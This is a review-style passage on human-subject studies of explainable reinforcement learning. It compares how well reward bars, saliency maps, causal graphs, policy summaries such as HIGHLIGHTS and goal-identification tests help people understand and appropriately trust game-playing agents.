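On four decisions, at least three-quarters of the control group were right without any explanation. On two others, the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. On one of these two, everyone who saw only the bars was wrong. The agent's own health seems to have mattered there, and some of those who were right had combined the bars with the saliency maps.

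Bars did help at all three decisions with an enemy tank, where people who had seen them predicted the agent's behavior better than those who hadn't. Participants often expected the agent to attack a tank that was threatening a friendly city, but the agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy. None of the six types of reward was for damaging tanks, so people who saw the bars may have noticed that tanks didn't have one.

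At three of the 14 decisions, people who had seen both explanations did worst and the control group did best. One person in the control group correctly picked the enemy with the lowest health, while someone who had seen both explanations tried to weigh the tank's health, then friend or enemy status, then the enemy's health, and got it wrong. But even if all four groups had been equally good, this pattern would be likely to appear by chance at one or two decisions.

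The timing is stronger evidence that people had too much to take in. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) is a longer account of the experiment. It estimates how long people would need with both explanations by adding the extra time for bars and for one row of maps to the control group's time. People who had both took longer than this estimate at every decision. They also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. People who saw bars reported significantly more mental effort than people who saw only saliency maps. The researchers suggest letting people call up an explanation when they need one.

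### Reward bars in other games

Saulières found only 31 papers that explain an agent's action by its expected outcomes, ten of them through rewards. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) report one later test in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained agents with different priorities in a motorway driving game and in Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game of eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. They asked 127 people about the drivers and 159 about the Pac-Man agents. For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping right, people said which one the agent prioritised or that it was indifferent.

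Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both games, whether they saw typical situations or a policy summary. One driving agent had received 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right. People who saw the bars identified its priorities 44% to 55% of the time, compared with 18% to 26% for people who didn't.

These results are stronger than those for the strategy game, but the task was also closer to reading the answer off a chart. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that it may have suited the reward bars too well. People who saw the bars were right more often than those who watched policy summaries without them, but were no more confident.

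Reward decomposition has the advantage that the agent acts on the numbers in the bars, whereas a program computes a saliency map afterwards. But designers have to build the decomposition into the training, and they need a reward that splits into parts people can understand. The bars also show the agent's predicted rewards, which may be wrong, as they were for the tank.

### Testing what people read into saliency maps

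Saliency maps cause a different problem when people treat them as evidence of a strategy. Atrey and colleagues found that 40 of the 46 claims they collected proposed an explanation of an agent's behaviour, rather than only describing what it focused on. Some could hardly be tested, such as a claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. The researchers recommend stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should follow, so that someone can change the game and check whether the agent behaves as predicted.

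Besides the tunnels in Breakout, they did this for two claims about Amidar, a game much like Pac-Man. The maps often highlighted the score on the screen almost as strongly as the player's own figure, possibly because the agent used the score to guide where it went next. The researchers froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, set it to random numbers or kept resetting it to zero. All of these changes reduced the agent's rewards, usually because it died early. The size of the reduction varied, but the brightness of the score on the saliency map hardly changed. The map had drawn attention to something that affected the agent, and that few people would have thought to check, but it couldn't show how the agent used it.

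The second claim was that enemies became more salient as they approached, because the agent had learned to avoid them. This looked convincing when the researchers watched the game. But in 1,000 recorded frames, one of the five enemies was somewhat more salient when it was close, another was somewhat less salient, and the other three showed no significant relationship between salience and distance. When the researchers moved the enemies, there was almost no relationship for any of the five.

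Atrey and colleagues tested one trained agent in each game, so their results don't show how often such claims are wrong. The practice they criticised is still common. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers typically make saliency maps for a single agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye. It proposes instead to measure how an agent's attention patterns develop.

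Anderson and colleagues changed whole objects, which avoids some of the unnatural pictures that blurring creates, but claims about strategy still need to be tested.

### Object saliency against plain screenshots

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, made another kind of object-based map for a Ms. Pac-Man agent. Their program paints over one object with the background colour and subtracts an action's new Q-value from the original. The result is positive if the object makes the action more attractive and negative if it makes it less attractive. Shading on the map shows the direction of this effect, which the strategy-game maps omit.

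Forty people first watched short clips of the game and judged whether a set of saliency maps came from the same clip. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so they could read the maps, but with difficulty. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half to 65.5% in the second.

The participants then watched ten new clips that each stopped just before an important move, and predicted where Pac-Man would go. After each clip, half the participants saw three screenshots and the other half saw the three matching saliency maps. The saliency group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, but the difference was not significant.

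The averages don't show how much the results differed between some clips. In one, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or keep going down towards some pellets. In the screenshot group, 75% expected the agent to go for the cherry, as a human player might. In the saliency-map group, 60% expected it to keep going down, which it did. The saliency-map group also did better on one other clip, and the screenshot group did better on a third. Iyer and colleagues point out that the screenshot group could see walls and recognise objects, which was harder on the maps. A fairer test would have given one group both screenshots and maps. Saliency maps also did poorly in a later experiment, where people had to identify a Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal.

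### Explaining how an action leads to a reward

A reward bar shows how much an agent expects to gain from an action, but not how the action produces that gain. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, tried to explain this for an agent that played a simplified StarCraft II. They drew a graph with arrows showing how quantities in the game affect one another. For example, supply depots allow a larger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings. Each arrow is tied to an action, such as building a depot or training soldiers. While the agent trained, a program estimated the strength of each effect.

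To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from that action to the rewards and reports the first and last steps. If someone asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks, the program calculates that the agent has one depot but three would be best. It then reports that more depots serve the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

The researchers divided 120 people into four equal groups. Participants watched the same five clips, with or without explanations, and then predicted the agent's next action in eight new ones. They got two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know". People given causal explanations averaged 10.90 out of 16, significantly more than the 8.53 averaged by people given no explanation. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people given no explanation had learned very little they could use. People given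 a simpler explanation, which named only the quantity an action was likely to increase, averaged 8.97. Trust in the agent did not differ significantly between the groups.

People tend to explain an action by what it makes possible next. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 follow-up, found this in 240 explanations that participants wrote, and therefore added the next important action to the causal explanation, as in "train soldiers to enable an attack". In a test with 90 people, these explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but better than the plain causal explanation in only one. In that scenario, people had to choose their own next action to help the agent, and they were right 81% of the time with the new explanations, compared with 50% with the plain ones.

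Both methods need researchers to draw the arrows, but *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) uses a program to find them. Experts choose the quantities, such as the number of heavy soldiers on each side. The program uses recorded games to estimate how a change in one quantity affects another while the rest stay the same. It draws an arrow if the effect is clearly above or below zero, and produces an overall graph for the agent's games and a smaller one for each situation.

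The three researchers tested the graphs on eight experienced strategy-game players, using a small game called MicroRTS. Each player answered multiple-choice questions under two conditions, with different questions in each. In one, they could see the causal graph for the current situation but couldn't look back at earlier ones. In the other, they could look back and see Shapley-based scores for each feature, but had no graph. One question asked which of eight plans the agent would choose in response to an enemy that was building heavy soldiers.

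All 8 answers given with the graphs were correct, compared with 4 of 8 without them. If each expert answered once under each condition, four did better with the graph and none did worse, which is suggestive but could easily be chance. The researchers call the study exploratory. Another of their questions was which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy soldiers, and an arrow on the graph could nearly give the answer.

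Which arrows appear also depends on how much certainty the program requires. One expert, for example, was puzzled by a pair of arrows showing that heavy soldiers reduced the number of ranged ones and vice versa. The experimenter explained that the agent was trading off production of one type against the other. In the overall graph, both arrows disappear when the program requires 99% certainty instead of 95%.

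Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller describe the graphs as models of the agent's behaviour, which need not match the network's calculations. The tank's paranoia would be hard to find in such a graph, because the trained agent rarely harmed its allies. Eight people noticed the paranoia, and all of them had seen the values the agent acted on.

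## Showing people a few critical moments of an agent's behaviour

Reward bars, saliency maps and causal graphs help an observer understand one decision at a time. Someone deciding whether to ride in a self-driving car needs to know how it behaves in general, but its policy covers far more situations than anyone could watch. Amir and Amir (2018) point out in *HIGHLIGHTS* that recordings from the car's makers may include an hour in a traffic jam, and that viewers may stop paying attention before anything important happens.

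Random clips take less time, but they mostly show common situations. If one clip in 100 shows a child running into the road, five random clips have only about a 5% chance of including one. The viewer will probably see the car cruising along an empty road, where good and bad policies look much the same.

In 2018, two research groups working in parallel proposed policy summaries made of the moments when the agent's choice of action matters most.

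### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call such moments *critical states*. On an empty motorway, a car can slow a little or drift slightly to one side without much effect on the journey. But when a car ahead slams on its brakes, the choice of action matters a great deal.

The researchers give two definitions. One uses the agent's Q-values:

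criticality = highest Q-value − average Q-value of all the actions

A state is critical if acting at random in it would be worse than taking the best action by more than a threshold.

The other definition uses the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how random its choice of action is. A state is critical if the policy has low entropy there. A policy that gives each of four actions a 25% chance has an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four actions. If it takes one action 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, its entropy is about 0.24 bits. This definition works only if the agent acts randomly when its choice doesn't matter. Many trained agents almost always take the same action in a given state, which would make every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so the agent acts predictably only where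 that increases its total reward.

In practice, they found the Q-values more reliable, because an agent can sometimes collect the bonus through a quirk of the simulator. For example, if the simulator caps steering commands at some limit, the agent can vary its commands beyond that limit without changing how the car steers.

People are supposed to look through the critical states before they use the agent, and to reject it if they find a serious error. The agent might take the wrong action in a critical state, treat a harmless state as critical (a *false positive*), or fail to treat a dangerous one as critical (a *false negative*). People who accept the agent but supervise it should take control whenever they think a state is critical but the agent's examples included nothing like it.

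### Planted errors in Pong

Huang and colleagues recruited 72 people online to find out how people react to each kind of error. They showed them Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Participants first judged which of six game states were critical. They agreed on two, and in both the ball was about to reach the agent's paddle.

Five groups of participants then each saw a different set of critical states, which the researchers had assembled by hand. One set was correct, and each of the others contained a single error. A sixth group read only that the policy won 95% of its games. Finally, participants rated the agent and decided, for each of the original six states, whether they would take control.

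*Appropriate trust* here meant taking control in a critical state if the examples suggested that the agent would get it wrong, and otherwise leaving the agent alone. An example of a wrong action sharply reduced people's trust and willingness to use the agent. False positives and false negatives did not significantly reduce either. People who saw them took control somewhat more often in the two critical states, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.11). Almost half of those who saw the correct set also took control in a critical state, although they had seen the agent handle a similar one.

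So people reacted strongly to a visible mistake and only weakly, if at all, to a missing state. Each group had only about 12 people, too few to detect a modest effect.

### Two driving policies

The main study used policies for a simulated car that could steer past slower traffic but not brake. Policy A had trained for 10,000 rounds and policy B for 3,000. They crashed at similar rates overall, once every 700 time steps for A and once every 640 for B, but B failed in a few simple situations that A could handle.

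Huang and colleagues ran each of two policies for 10,000 steps and kept the most critical 10% of the states. They sorted these into ten groups of similar states and picked the most critical one from each. Sixty people took part. One group saw these ten states for each policy, another saw a one-minute run, and a third saw random states. The participants rated both policies and said how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

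This time, appropriate trust meant trusting A more than B. People who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from B than from A, while the other two groups were not. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

That is a lenient definition, because someone who trusted both policies far too much could still meet it by trusting B slightly less. People who had seen critical states were also less inclined than the others to take control from either policy in the seven critical situations, and B failed in at least two of those. Seeing critical states helped people tell the policies apart, but it may also have made them too willing to leave B in control.

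Huang and colleagues leave open what to do about a policy that performs well but has critical states that make no sense. They suspect people shouldn't trust it, because it will probably fail in situations unlike those it trained on.

### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

Amir and Amir compare the best action with the worst one instead of the average:

importance = highest Q-value − lowest Q-value

If an agent has three actions worth 10, 9 and 9, the importance is 1 and the choice hardly matters. If they are worth 10, −50 and 9, it is 60, because one of the actions would be a disaster. The two formulas differ most when the agent has many actions:

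| Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 9 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 10, −50, 9 | 60 | 20.33 |
| 10, −50 and eight actions worth 9 | 60 | 6.8 |

Amir and Amir concede that their measure may not suit agents with many possible actions, because nearly every state then includes a terrible action that the agent would never take.

Their algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, builds a summary while the agent plays 50 simulated games:

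1. At each step, it calculates the importance of the current state.
2. It keeps the five most important states. Once it has five, a new state gets in only by beating the least important of them.
3. It turns each state into a clip of 40 steps, ten of which come after the important moment. Without them, viewers might see Pac-Man meet a ghost but not whether he escaped.
4. After picking a state, it ignores the next 50, so that clips don't overlap.

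The five clips can still be very similar. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. Suppose a summary contains an escape from a ghost (importance 60) and a chance to eat a power pellet (importance 40). If the agent then makes another, similar escape with an importance of 59, the basic algorithm could drop the pellet clip to make room for it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new escape with the first one and leaves the summary unchanged because the new one is less important.

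### Choosing the better player

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Ms. Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. People watched summaries of two agents, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

In the first experiment, 40 people saw summaries from HIGHLIGHTS, random clips and the first clips of a run. The odds of a correct choice (correct choices per wrong one) were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant for only one of the three pairs of agents. The first clips misled people when they compared the best agent with the worst, possibly because the best agent took more risks early on.

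Another 48 people compared HIGHLIGHTS, its more varied version and random clips. Both versions of HIGHLIGHTS clearly beat random clips, and the varied version was significantly better than the basic one for the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart. The varied version's summary of the weakest agent showed a ghost catching Pac-Man, which many people mentioned when explaining their choice.

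People's confidence often didn't match their accuracy. In the second experiment, they made better choices with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people can't judge whether a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it left out.

### Adding explanations to the clips

A clip shows what an agent did but not why. Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes three studies in which he and his colleagues tested what people gain when a summary also explains single decisions. All three used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One agent earned points only for power pellets, and another lost extra points when a ghost caught it.

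The first study had 133 participants and added saliency maps to the clips as green highlighting. Participants had to pick the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. To measure appropriate trust, Huber also had them choose which of two agents should play for them. For comparison, some participants saw clips of situations the agent often met.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Chose the better agent | Score for picking objects |
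|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | No | 54% | 1.50 |
| Typical | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

Without saliency maps, HIGHLIGHTS significantly improved both results. The maps made no significant difference to either. People who saw both the HIGHLIGHTS clips and the maps wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies than people who saw only the clips, but this could be chance (p = 0.088). The clips helped people recognise an agent's goal, and the maps helped some notice that it mainly used information from the area around Pac-Man. People mentioned the maps' highlighting in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers, and some found it hard to follow in a video.

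The second study, Septon and colleagues' Pac-Man experiment on agents' priorities, combined reward bars with still images. Without the bars, people did better with important moments than with typical ones. With the bars, the choice of moments made no significant difference overall. Huber thinks the bars were so effective that the choice of moments hardly mattered. An exception may be an agent whose bars for ordinary pellets and edible blue ghosts were nearly equal. With the bars, 31% of people who saw important moments recognised that it preferred the ghosts, compared with 20% of those who saw typical ones. In the motorway game, summaries without bars did not help, perhaps because the car has few ways to behave differently.

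The third study tested *counterfactual* explanations, which are altered pictures of the game in which the agent would have chosen another action. People moved a slider to change the original picture into the altered one. They could earn one point for each of three agents by identifying the object that most influenced its choices. They averaged 0.80 points out of 3 when they saw only important moments, 1.18 when they also saw altered pictures made with an older method, and 1.65 when those pictures were made with a new method that Huber and his colleagues had developed.

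The gain may be smaller than it looks. Each group started with 30 people, but the researchers excluded seven from the group with the new method and none from the group without counterfactuals. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the altered pictures, a check on diligence that didn't apply to the group without them.

Better knowledge of the agents' strategies didn't help people choose an agent that would survive longer or score more. Huber points out that choosing well also takes knowledge of the game. A Pac-Man that takes risks to chase blue ghosts can outscore one that survives longer, though many people assume that longer survival means a higher score.

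Unlike choices of this kind, ratings of trust have no right answers. In the human study in *ReShap* (2026), people watch pairs of clips, one of an agent's original policy and one of a more readable substitute, and rate their trust in each from 1 to 5. Similar ratings would suggest that people find the two policies equally reliable, but not that this judgement is correct.

### Summaries for teams of agents

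To understand a team of robots, an observer also needs to know which robots work together and in what order they do things. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) study teams in which each robot follows its own policy and sees only what is near it. For each run, their program draws a diagram of the tasks, labels each task with the robots that did it, and adds arrows to show their order.

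Suppose one robot clears rubble and another treats a victim, and then they put out a fire together. Arrows lead to the fire from both the rubble and the victim. No arrow connects the rubble and the victim, because the robots have no shared clock and either task may have come first.

Twenty people answered questions such as which robots were most likely to do a task. They got an average of 4.25 out of 6 right when they saw the three most common plans from 100 runs, converted from diagrams into tables and lists of rules. They got 3.1 right when they saw a separate flowchart for each robot.

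The program also answers questions about when robots do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, and what they do next. If the order of two tasks is unclear, the answer includes the word "may", as in "task B may need to be completed". In a test with 21 people, participants made significantly more correct predictions for all three types of question with these answers than with answers merged from separate accounts of each robot. The merged answers were a weak comparison because they left out uncertain conditions and anything about cooperation. The test also didn't measure how well people predicted without an explanation.

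The scenario in that test had four robots and four tasks. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the program's answers to "when" questions contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones, so they would be of little use to a supervisor.

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) tested explanations drawn from an agent's learned policy with people who were teamed with that agent. It found signs of faster learning but no lasting gain in performance, and spoken explanations weakened the bond people felt with the agent. The proposed reason is that the agent's behaviour didn't match the intentions it announced.

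### Dangers that the agent does not recognise

Huang et al. and Amir and Amir both use the agent's own value estimates to pick important moments, and those estimates can be wrong. Suppose a car has three actions that are really worth 10, −50 and 9, but it has learned to value them at 8, 10 and 9. It will take the disastrous second action, but the state's importance is only 10 − 8 = 2, so the summary will probably leave that state out. Random clips would at least have a small chance of including the crash.

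Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may not recognise the states that people consider important. In their first experiment, people significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to other clips only for the best agent. This may be because the other agents' Q-values were less accurate, or because weaker agents have fewer skills to show. The summaries can still include failures, such as the weakest agent's death in one of them.

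Huang and colleagues rely on people to notice when a dangerous state is missing. Their Pong experiment gives little reason to expect that people will, even though the game was simple and there were very few examples. The task is harder with a real car. If none of ten critical states includes a red light, the car may not treat red lights as critical, or it may rank other states as more critical. The researchers suggest working out what people wrongly infer from the examples and then showing them further states to correct it.

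Another remedy is to compare agents. Amir and Amir propose combining several agents' estimates of importance, or showing the states in which two agents would act differently. *I Don't Think So* (2021) develops the second idea, because agents of very different ability can behave alike in the states that both consider important, which makes their summaries look alike. A competent agent would brake where the car in the example does not, so a summary of their disagreements would include that dangerous state even though the car gives it an importance of only 2. But if both agents overlooked the danger, they would act alike and the summary would miss it again. Saulières lists eight papers on critical states and only two on comparing policies.

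The best comparison would be with an optimal policy, which takes the best possible action in every state, but anyone who had one would have little need for the agent's flawed policy. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers this comparison because criticality would then depend only on the situation and not on the agent's mistakes. The paper still uses the agent's own policy in its definition, but concedes that this can cause problems when the policy is wrong.

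Researchers can also choose examples without considering their importance. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) looks for examples that would best help someone work out what the agent does elsewhere, including where it does badly. According to Huber, such summaries improved people's predictions when they matched how people generalise from examples, but people may generalise differently in different settings.

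A program can also summarise whole runs in words. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, turned 50 runs of an agent in a small grid world into written descriptions and had the language model GPT-4 Turbo summarise them. One summary described an agent's unnecessary turns when obstacles were close together, a weakness the model identified without using Q-values. The summary would still omit any danger that never came up in the 50 runs.

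Six reinforcement-learning researchers checked the summaries against videos of the agents and endorsed about 82% of the points on average. One error was a claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls", which none of the experts who assessed it accepted. In a test with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the text to clips from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. But the text gave participants no significant advantage when they had to match a summary to one of three agents. For an agent that could see only a few squares around it, people who had read the text were significantly more confident in their answers, but not significantly more accurate.

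## Guessing a Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal from an explanation

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, by Mark Towers and three colleagues, compared people's confidence with their accuracy for four other kinds of explanation. The researchers trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each on a different reward, and asked 100 people to choose which goal an agent was pursuing. The correct answer was the reward the agent had trained on. In earlier Pac-Man experiments, people had instead judged which objects or rewards mattered most to an agent.

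### Four goals and 320 questions

The agents had these goals:

- Eat dots. The agent gets 1 point for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts. The agent gets 1 point for each of the four energy pills in the maze. A pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the agent gets 1 point for each blue ghost it eats.
- Survive. The agent gets half a point for every time step it stays alive.
- Lose a life. The agent loses half a point for every time step it stays alive.

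An agent trained to lose a life does best by running into a ghost. Ignoring discounting, it loses 5 points if it dies after 10 steps and 50 if it dies after 100. The researchers included this goal because a developer looking for faults has to recognise behaviour that no sensible player would choose.

They picked 20 moments from the agents' games and generated all four types of explanation for each of the four agents at each moment, which made 320 questions. Each person answered 16 questions, four for each type of explanation, and five people answered each question. Every screenshot appeared equally often with each agent, so people couldn't infer the goal from the screenshot alone. Someone who ignored the explanations would be right 25% of the time on average, even if they always gave the same answer.

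### How much one step can reveal

Most earlier tests asked people to predict an agent's next action, which they can often do without knowing the goal behind it. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man is in a corridor and can only go left or right. At least two of the four agents must then go the same way. There is therefore a limit to how often an observer could identify the goal, even if they knew exactly which step each agent would take:

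best possible accuracy = number of different steps the agents would take / 4

If all four agents go left, seeing the step doesn't help the observer, who guesses right 25% of the time. If some go left and some go right, the best possible accuracy is 50%. It reaches 100% only at a junction where every agent goes a different way. The agents are easier to tell apart over longer play. Two agents may both turn away from a ghost, but the one whose goal is to eat dots will then clear a corridor, which doesn't help the one whose goal is to survive.

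### The four explanations

Two of the explanations looked ahead:

- A video of a similar past situation. The program searches a record of the agent's earlier play for the moment most like the current one and shows what the agent did next. To compare moments, a neural network turns each one into a short list of numbers, and the program picks the closest list.
- A forecast of rewards. Instead of a single Q-value for each action, the agent estimates the reward at each of the next 40 steps separately. For the robot at the junction with a discount factor of 0.9, the forecast would be 0, 0, 4.05 for turning right and 1, 0, 0 for turning left. Each list adds up to the Q-value. People saw the forecast as a bar chart, with a written description.

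The other two were about the next action only:

- A description of the next action, such as "move left".
- A saliency map of the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action.

Like the bars in the strategy game, the reward forecast breaks down a Q-value, but by time rather than by type of reward.

### Right answers and common mistakes

The table shows how often people chose the right goal.

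| Explanation | All goals | Eat dots | Pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 41% | 69% | 58% | 44% |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 31% | 32% | 26% | 50% |
| Next action | 28.7% | 25% | 18% | 46% | 26% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 26% | 21% | 27% | 16% |

People did clearly better than guessing for every goal only when they saw the video. Even then, when the agent's goal was to eat dots, they chose "pills and ghosts" slightly more often (46 times) than the right answer (41 times). The mistake is easy to make because Ms. Pac-Man eats dots wherever she goes and may pick up an energy pill on the way. People also chose "pills and ghosts" 28 times when the agent's goal was to die. Both goals can lead an agent to run towards ghosts, and a short clip may end before the reason is clear.

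The reward forecast helped people mainly when the agent's goal was to lose a life, the only goal with negative rewards. People could recognise this goal from the sign of the bars, and they seldom chose "lose a life" for the other three agents. But when they chose one of the three remaining goals for those agents, they were right 32% of the time, about the same as the 33% expected from guessing. So most people seem to have learned only whether the rewards were positive or negative.

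The forecast also contained patterns that could help identify the goal. An agent that eats dots can expect a reward every two or three steps, one that eats pills and ghosts only every 20 or 30, and one that survives gets the same reward at every step. But to use these patterns, people had to work out what rewards each goal would produce. When the agent's goal was to survive, they chose "eat dots" 42 times and the right answer 27 times, perhaps because both goals bring frequent rewards. The next-action description was easy to read, but it often didn't contain enough information to identify the goal.

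With the next-action description, people chose "survive" 46% of the time for the agent that was trying to survive, but they also chose it 33% of the time for the other agents, so the 46% overstates how well they recognised its goal. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe that an agent was trying to survive or eat dots rather than to die. People who answered correctly with this explanation also tended to take longer, perhaps because they were imagining how each goal might lead to the action described. The other explanations showed no such difference, and one result like this among four comparisons could be chance.

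With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. The researchers think this happened because the network relied on different parts of the screen from those people associate with each goal. But guessing would explain some margins equally well because they are so small (30 to 27 in one case), and the overall score was not significantly below 25%. The agent whose goal was to die may be an exception, since people answered that its goal was to eat dots 37 times and gave the right answer only 16 times.

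A saliency map is a poor guide to goals because a highlighted ghost could be one that the agent is trying to eat, avoid or run into. The same method did help chess players in an experiment by Puri and colleagues, where they solved 72% of puzzles with the saliency maps and 57% without them. The players had to find a good move, so it helped to know which pieces mattered to that move.

### Confidence and accuracy

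After each answer, people rated their confidence on a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". After finishing with each type of explanation, they rated how well it had helped them understand the agent's goal.

| Explanation | Correct | Answers given confidently | Correct when confident | Understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
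| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

The "confident" columns combine "confident" and "very confident". Altogether, people were confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and 38% of those were right.

For the next-action description, only ten of the 48 "very confident" answers (20.8%) were correct, while guessing would have produced about 12. Accuracy was 29.7% for "confident" answers, 28.7% for neutral ones, 28.6% for "unconfident" ones and 55.6% for "very unconfident" ones, though there were only nine answers in that last group. Towers and colleagues describe accuracy as falling with each step up in confidence, which overstates the pattern. It is safer to conclude that people's confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right.

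With the video, confidence predicted accuracy better. Accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones, although four of the five "very unconfident" answers were right.

People's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how accurately they guessed the agent's goal. They found the next-action description almost as helpful as the video, but were right about half as often with it. They rated the reward forecast lowest for understanding and ease of use, but it came second for accuracy. Nobody told people when they were wrong, and they may have rated the next-action description highly because they could easily invent a reason for a single step. For example, if Ms. Pac-Man moves away from a ghost, "survive" is a plausible goal.

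The researchers conclude that the explanations led people to overestimate their ability to identify goals. The experiment can't quite show this, because no group saw the screenshots without an explanation. This hardly matters for accuracy, since the balanced design guarantees that guesses made without an explanation would be right 25% of the time on average. But we don't know how confident people would have been with a screenshot alone. It's also hard to say how overconfident the participants were, because "confident" on a five-point scale doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right.

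### Testing what people can do

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should judge explanations mainly by what people can do with them. They call this *actionability*, an explanation's ability to affect people's behaviour. People's opinions of an explanation, by contrast, can depend on how a question is worded and who answers it. For a developer checking an agent, the right test might be whether they can predict its next action, identify its goal, or find a change to the situation that would make it act differently. For people who work alongside an agent, it might be how well the team does its task, or how often the person and the agent get in each other's way.

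The choice of test also limits which explanations researchers can compare. An explanation that states the next action would reveal the answer on a next-action test, and one that states the goal would reveal it on a goal test. Gyevnar and Towers therefore suggest also asking about *subgoals*, such as crossing the nearest bridge. Subgoals are useful on long runs, where people learn too little from the next action and the final goal is too far off. But researchers have no agreed way to determine an agent's true subgoal, so they might have to label each situation by hand.

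They still want researchers to ask people for their opinions, because people may not adopt an explanation they dislike, even if it works well. Comparing opinions with performance can also show when an explanation has given people strong but false beliefs, which could leave them worse off than if they had no explanation.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on, placebo explanations and no explanation. People who got explanations they could act on performed significantly better on the main measure, though not every comparison of scores was significant. The groups' answers to the final survey did not differ significantly, so a study that relied on the survey might have concluded that the explanations made no difference.

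Many researchers don't test their explanations on people. In a 2024 survey of the field, Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers. Probably even fewer tested participants' performance, because Gyevnar and Towers report that researchers who do involve people commonly rely on participants' opinions.

### Following a decision tree

Questions with right answers don't always test whether people understand the agent. *ReShap* describes a program that trains a decision tree to imitate a Ms. Pac-Man agent. Fifty people looked at four game situations and worked out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded their answers and how long they took, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree.

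The tree uses 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, and none of them has a plain meaning. In the paper's worked example, feature 13 is 6.81, above the threshold of 0.81, so the reader takes the right-hand branch. Feature 7 is 0, below its threshold of 1.97, and feature 11 is 11.71, below 20.08. This leads to action 7. Anyone who can compare numbers can get the answer without knowing whether the agent is chasing a ghost or running away from one. A high score on such questions would show that people can follow the tree, but not that they know what the agent is trying to do.

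The questions also don't match the tree. The paper gives values for features 2, 4 and 12 in each question, but the tree begins by checking feature 13, so nobody could answer the questions as printed by following that tree. The printed tree is also a shortened version of the one that produced the paper's game scores. The researchers tested only one kind of readable policy on people, and they acknowledge that future studies should compare several.

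How much people should trust such a tree depends on the game. In Ms. Pac-Man, the full tree scored about the same as the agents it imitated, so a high rating might be reasonable. In a Moon-landing game, a similar tree earned only 46% of one agent's score, although it chose the same action 78% of the time. Someone who judged that tree by the 78% figure would probably trust it too much, because a few wrong actions can ruin a landing.

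### Why the video did best

In the goal experiment, the explanations that looked ahead did better than those about the next action. But looking ahead can't be the whole reason the video succeeded, because the reward forecast also covered 40 steps and was useful for only one goal. The video differed in medium too, showing movement in a familiar game, and people are used to working out what someone wants from how they move. To separate the effect of looking ahead from that of the medium, researchers could compare a clip of one step with a longer clip, or a description of the next action with a written account of everything that happens in the video.

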